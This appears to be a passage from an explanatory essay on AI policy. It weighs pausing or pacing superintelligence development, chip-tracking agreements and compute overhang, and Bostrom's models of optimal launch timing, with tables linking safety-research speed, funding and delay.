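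Opponents of a unilateral pause think the danger of losing the lead is too great. Anthropic argues that democracies must stay ahead because the leading countries will shape the rules for AI. Amodei calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly for this reason and partly because he expects AI to bring enormous benefits. He wants democratic countries to slow down together, keep export controls and seek an agreement with China. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who often criticizes Anthropic, agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that the United States has a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions.

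Lifland goes further and wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate. He would have American developers resume only if China were determined to race, and then as slowly as they could without falling behind. Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world should stop regardless of what its rivals do.

### Keeping an agreement for ten years

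Plan A includes rivals, so it avoids the limit they would otherwise set on the delay. The two countries would find nearly all the advanced chips, move them to licensed data centres and let each other's auditors inspect the centres. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in data centres the size of small cities, and governments could use sales records to find many of the rest.

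The missing 1.5% of chips would become more dangerous over time. If algorithms kept improving sixfold a year, a secret project with 1.5% of today's chips could, after about 28 months, do what takes all of today's chips now. Progress should be slower under an agreement that restricts research, but Plan A also makes AI research public, so a secret project could use the results. A ten-year agreement would therefore need continued searches for hidden chips and limits on how fast everyone's algorithms improve.

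Politics may be a bigger obstacle. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that Plan A depends on political leaders seeing AI and competition with China as a single problem, and that most of them don't. The reader also thought that a government that believed in superintelligence would take over the AI companies rather than leave superintelligence under private control.

### How a pause could backfire

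Pausing AI development could make it more dangerous once it resumed. During a two-year pause, companies might keep buying chips. If their compute grew by 180% a year, as *AI Takeoff* assumes, they would have nearly eight times as much by the end. They could then make two years' worth of progress much faster, leaving safety researchers very little time with the new models after two extra years with the old ones. In 2023, Amodei thought that extra time with models too weak to show the important problems was worth little.

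AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* says that a slowdown leads to rapid progress later only if the restriction ends suddenly or somebody evades it, and if progress can then return to roughly where it would have been. The risk of rapid progress is therefore greatest if companies stockpile chips and a new government suddenly abolishes the rules. It is smaller if the rules also limit the supply of chips or are lifted gradually.

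A compute cap carries some of the same danger. If a government suddenly lifted a 15% cap, a developer could go back within days to using 66% of its compute for capability research, more than four times the capped share. While the cap was in place, though, the chips would have been serving customers and safety researchers instead of sitting idle. The AI Futures Project's Plan A addresses the danger of a sudden restart by having each country threaten to destroy the other's chips if the agreement collapses. That threat might deter cheating, but it would also create a new way for a crisis to escalate.

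Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, considers a pause a blunder because development would later resume from a worse position. He is more sympathetic to pacing, which lets a government adjust the speed of development to what its institutions can handle. But he complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) that nobody knows exactly what pacing means. He expects governments to try it anyway once the speed of progress frightens them, and if they haven't worked out the details by then, they may adopt a bad version. IFP gives the example of a proposed ban on AI data centres, which would slow AI research but also leave less compute for everyone, including safety researchers.

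## How long a delay is worth, and whether money can shorten it

Delaying superintelligence gives safety researchers more time, but people go on dying of diseases it might have cured. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) weighs these effects for people alive today, about 170,000 of whom die every day. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal. The patient may want to wait for a safer operation, but could die first.

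### Launching now or never

The simplest version of Bostrom's model allows only two choices, launching superintelligence at once or never. Without it, the average person has 40 years left. With it, medicine could keep everybody's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy as long as

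(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%.

The limit is so high because the calculation assumes people would live for 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. A reader commenting on the online edition of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* noted that the same calculation would favour killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that the calculation only covers life expectancy, and that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" on that basis could be highly misleading.

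### Waiting for a safer launch

The next version lets safety improve over time. Until the launch, everybody has a 2.5% chance of dying each year, which matches an average of 40 more years. The risk of the launch itself falls by a fixed percentage each year, so at 10% a year, a risk of 20% becomes 18% after one year. These are some of the waiting times that give people the longest life expectancy:

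| Risk falls each year by | Risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 58 years |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

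If the risk is low, the best choice is to launch now or within months. In most other cases, the best choice is a wait of less than ten years. The best wait is longest when the risk is very high and safety research makes slow to middling progress. If progress is even slower, waiting achieves too little to be worthwhile, and if it is fast, the risk soon becomes small enough to accept.

Some of the model's results are hard to accept. If the risk is 80% and falls by only 0.1% a year, the best choice in the model is to launch immediately, because a one in five chance of 1,400 years is worth 280 years on average.

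If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years. Bostrom then makes the model more realistic in three steps. Discounting future years by 3% a year lengthens the wait to 11.3 years. Assuming life after the launch is twice as good shortens it to 6.7 years, and allowing for people's dislike of gambling with their lives lengthens it again to 8.4.

The same steps matter much more when safety improves slowly. If the risk falls by 1% a year, discounting changes the best choice from launching now to waiting 29 years, and assuming that life is better after the launch changes it back to launching now. The model is therefore a poor guide for anyone who expects slow progress.

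### A pause at the last moment

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built an AI capable enough to launch, because researchers can then study the real system and use it to help them. In one scenario, developers build that AI in five years, and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. The annual rate of decline then rises to 70% for about four months, before dropping to 25% for a year, 5% for five years and 2% from then on.

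If the risk starts at 50% in this scenario, the best pause lasts 1.3 years and ends just as the fast progress does. If somebody could also speed up the first five years, the model's best plan would be what Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means skipping those years altogether and then pausing for the same 1.3 years.

Many supporters of pacing, including the AI Futures Project, would agree with the second half of that advice. The first half is riskier. Bostrom chose the rates of progress for illustration. A developer would also have to stop just when its rivals had most to gain by continuing. Bostrom notes that the leader is currently only a few months ahead, which is less than the recommended pause. A country that hurried to that point and then couldn't pause would have given up safety research for nothing.

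Gan finds that delaying a pause isn't always best, even if researchers learn more from later models, because waiting leaves people unprotected. Waiting is better only if stronger models make research more productive and the knowledge from an earlier pause would have lost much of its value by then.

### What faster safety research buys

Funding enters Bostrom's model through the speed of safety progress. A simplified example shows the effect. It is an illustration, not a forecast.

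Suppose the risk of a launch, P, starts at 20% and falls continuously at a rate r, and that 2.5% of people die each year while they wait. A little more waiting reduces the risk at a rate of r × P. It also costs the lives of people who would have benefited from a successful launch, at a rate of 2.5% × (1 − P). Waiting pays until the two are equal, which happens when

r × P/(1 − P) = 2.5%

| r | Best wait | Risk at launch | Chance of living until the launch and surviving it |
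|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | None | 20% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 2.9 years | 11% | 83% |
| 0.4 | 3.1 years | 6% | 87% |
| 0.8 | 2.4 years | 3% | 91% |
| 1.6 | 1.6 years | 1.5% | 95% |

Faster research (a higher r) at first lengthens the best delay, from none at r = 0.1, where research is too slow to justify waiting, to almost three years at r = 0.2. Raising r further to 0.8 cuts the remaining risk from 11% to 3% but shortens the best delay by only about half a year.

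Bostrom's fuller model has the same pattern. For a risk that starts at 50%, these are the results with all three of the later adjustments:

| Risk falls each year by | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.4 years | 48% |
| 10% | 8.4 years | 21% |
| 50% | 3.6 years | 4% |
| 90% | 1.6 years | 1% |

Money saves more time if a government sets a maximum risk and forbids a launch until researchers have reduced the risk to that level. In the illustration, getting from 20% down to 3% takes 9.4 years at r = 0.2 and 2.4 years at r = 0.8, where progress is four times as fast.

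Rivals may limit the delay instead. If a country can wait only one year, the risk falls from 20% to 16% at the slower research speed and to 9% at the faster one. With no delay, it stays at 20% regardless of research speed. Research funding and delay therefore make each other more valuable.

### How far money raises the speed

Nobody knows how much more money would speed up safety research. The earlier rough estimate put current spending at $250m to $400m a year, excluding the compute that companies use. If progress rises in proportion to spending, quadrupling its speed would cost $1bn to $1.6bn a year. If it rises with the square root of spending, because funders choose the best projects and people first, it would cost $4bn to $6.4bn a year. If researchers have to do the crucial experiments one after another, or wait for a model that doesn't exist yet, no budget would be enough to quadruple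 the speed.

In Gan's model, if a developer stopped capability research for a year and moved that compute to safety, its safety knowledge would grow 2.16 times as fast. In the illustration, that would raise r from 0.2 to about 0.43 and halve the remaining risk, but barely change how long it is best to wait. Both r and the 2.16 figure come from assumptions about how productive the research is.

Even a small effect could be worth a lot. Starting from r = 0.2, making safety progress 1% faster would raise each person's chance of surviving until and through the launch by 0.06 percentage points. Across the US population, that is about 200,000 lives, worth $2tn at Jones's value of $10m per life. This supports spending billions of dollars on research that might work, but only if the risk is around 20% and someone delays the launch.

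### The cost of a year's delay

Bostrom's 2.5% is probably too high for a short delay. It assumes that everyone is equally likely to die in any year, but most deaths come in old age. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.75% of the world's population. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, uses that lower rate in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (March 2026). The rate for people alive today would rise as they aged, so 0.75% suits a delay of a few years better than one of several decades.

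Counting future generations makes waiting cheaper still. They lose their chance to exist only if humanity dies out or never recovers from a disaster, so the cost of a delay is the risk that a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or something similar happens first. Carlsmith puts that at 0.1% a year, excluding AI. The next table puts all three rates into the illustration, with a risk that starts at 20%:

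| Yearly cost of waiting | Best wait and remaining risk at r = 0.2 | At r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (Bostrom) | 2.9 years, 11% | 2.4 years, 3% |
| 0.75% (people who die now) | 8.6 years, 3.6% | 3.8 years, 0.9% |
| 0.1% (humanity's survival) | 18.5 years, 0.5% | 6.3 years, 0.1% |

Faster research shortens the best wait more when people give more weight to the future. It saves about seven months at Bostrom's discount rate and 12 years at the lowest rate. The longest estimates are the least reliable because they assume that research never slows down, while in Bostrom's scenarios it slows to 2% a year.

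A little concern for future people changes Bostrom's results. One reader reran the model for people who would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the delay rose from eight months to 11 years. Those people could still expect to live 1,008 years, instead of 1,120.

Counting future generations doesn't justify waiting until the risk is zero. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) finds that accepting a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. Selfish actors who value their own survival would accept more risk. Binder warns that spreading safety techniques might therefore not always reduce the danger, since it could persuade these actors to launch.

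*The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* disputes that the argument from future generations follows from utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most wellbeing. One difficulty is that a utilitarian would also have to count any wellbeing experienced by AI systems that replaced humanity.

### What people alive today want

Bostrom says that the focus on existing people is only one part of a fuller view, and has left an analysis that includes future generations for later. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that existing people care about more than how long and how well they live. Many want humanity to continue after them, so a model that leaves out this wish doesn't describe their interests.

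Bostrom does consider people's concern for one another. A grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they might want an earlier one for her sake, so the effects could roughly cancel out. This argument covers only people already alive. In the online discussion, Bostrom added that governments spend far more on current citizens than on people who might live thousands of years from now. That is true, but it doesn't show that voters would be indifferent to extinction.

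Häggström also thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before taking such a gamble. In a poll cited by *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. That figure doesn't measure how many of them would change their minds if they expected superintelligence to cure a disease they had.

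Bostrom also points out that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch, and less to lose, than other people do. Giving extra weight to the worst off, as many ethical theories do, would therefore shorten the best delay.

All of this assumes that superintelligence would bring enormous medical gains. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of eight months if people could live for 1,400 years afterwards, but nearly 11 years if they gained only 20 extra years. Better medicine from other sources would also make waiting less harmful. Bostrom suggests that if ageing slowed by 90% within five years without superintelligence, people might prefer to wait 50 years, because most of them would still be alive.

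### Carlsmith's case for restraint

Carlsmith argues that safety research takes time, even if AI systems do most of it. In his view, people who accept that humanity might need more time to survive, but rule out slowing down, have no plan for surviving if it does. He therefore wants governments and companies to build the means of slowing down now, so they can use them if the evidence becomes more worrying.

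Carlsmith expects that at least a few years of delay would be worthwhile in an ideal world where everybody slowed down together and could restart when it made sense. A further year is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage points, depending on whose interests count. Carlsmith thinks researchers could easily achieve that reduction each year for several years, though maybe not for decades. The same reasoning counts against waiting for a mathematical proof of safety, because every extra year of delay also has downsides.

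Carlsmith also gives an example in which two rival countries would both be right to wait. The chance of extinction is 50% if one country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. A country that expects its rival to rush has a reason to rush too, but if the rival is waiting, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk.

The practical obstacles are greatest between countries. Somebody has to decide when an AI system is safe enough for work to continue. Within one country, a regulator can examine a company's secret methods and keep them from its competitors. An international body would probably have staff from rival countries, and the United States would assume that anything it showed them would reach China. Carlsmith worries even more about giving one country or organisation so much power over AI that it could abuse that power.

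Some campaigners for a ban want researchers to stop working on alignment. Carlsmith disagrees, because technical work could help whether or not countries slow down. Delay without research achieves little. In Gan's model, a pause with no useful safety work only exposes people to the existing danger for longer.

### Pauses that do harm

Bostrom's calculations treat the launch date as something that one person can set. In practice, a badly run pause could be worse than none:

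- **It could come too early.** People would decide that it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered.
- **It could move the work elsewhere.** Less careful developers or secret military projects might take over.
- **It could produce paperwork instead of safety.** Companies would then put their effort into complying with rules that didn't reduce the danger.
- **It could never end.** Whoever was in charge might always have a reason to put off the launch for another year, and people would lose the benefits for good.
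- **It could need too much enforcement.** A state powerful enough to stop all AI research could also use that power against its citizens.

The danger of a pause depends on who pauses. Bostrom is most comfortable with a leading developer pausing while it is ahead, because that needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. A government ban could last longer but might also continue after it was no longer needed. A strict worldwide ban would carry the greatest risk of becoming permanent, since no country would be left to continue the work.

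Bostrom also mentions that a campaign for a pause could have a benefit even if it fails, because governments that refuse to slow AI down might agree to spend more on safety research instead.
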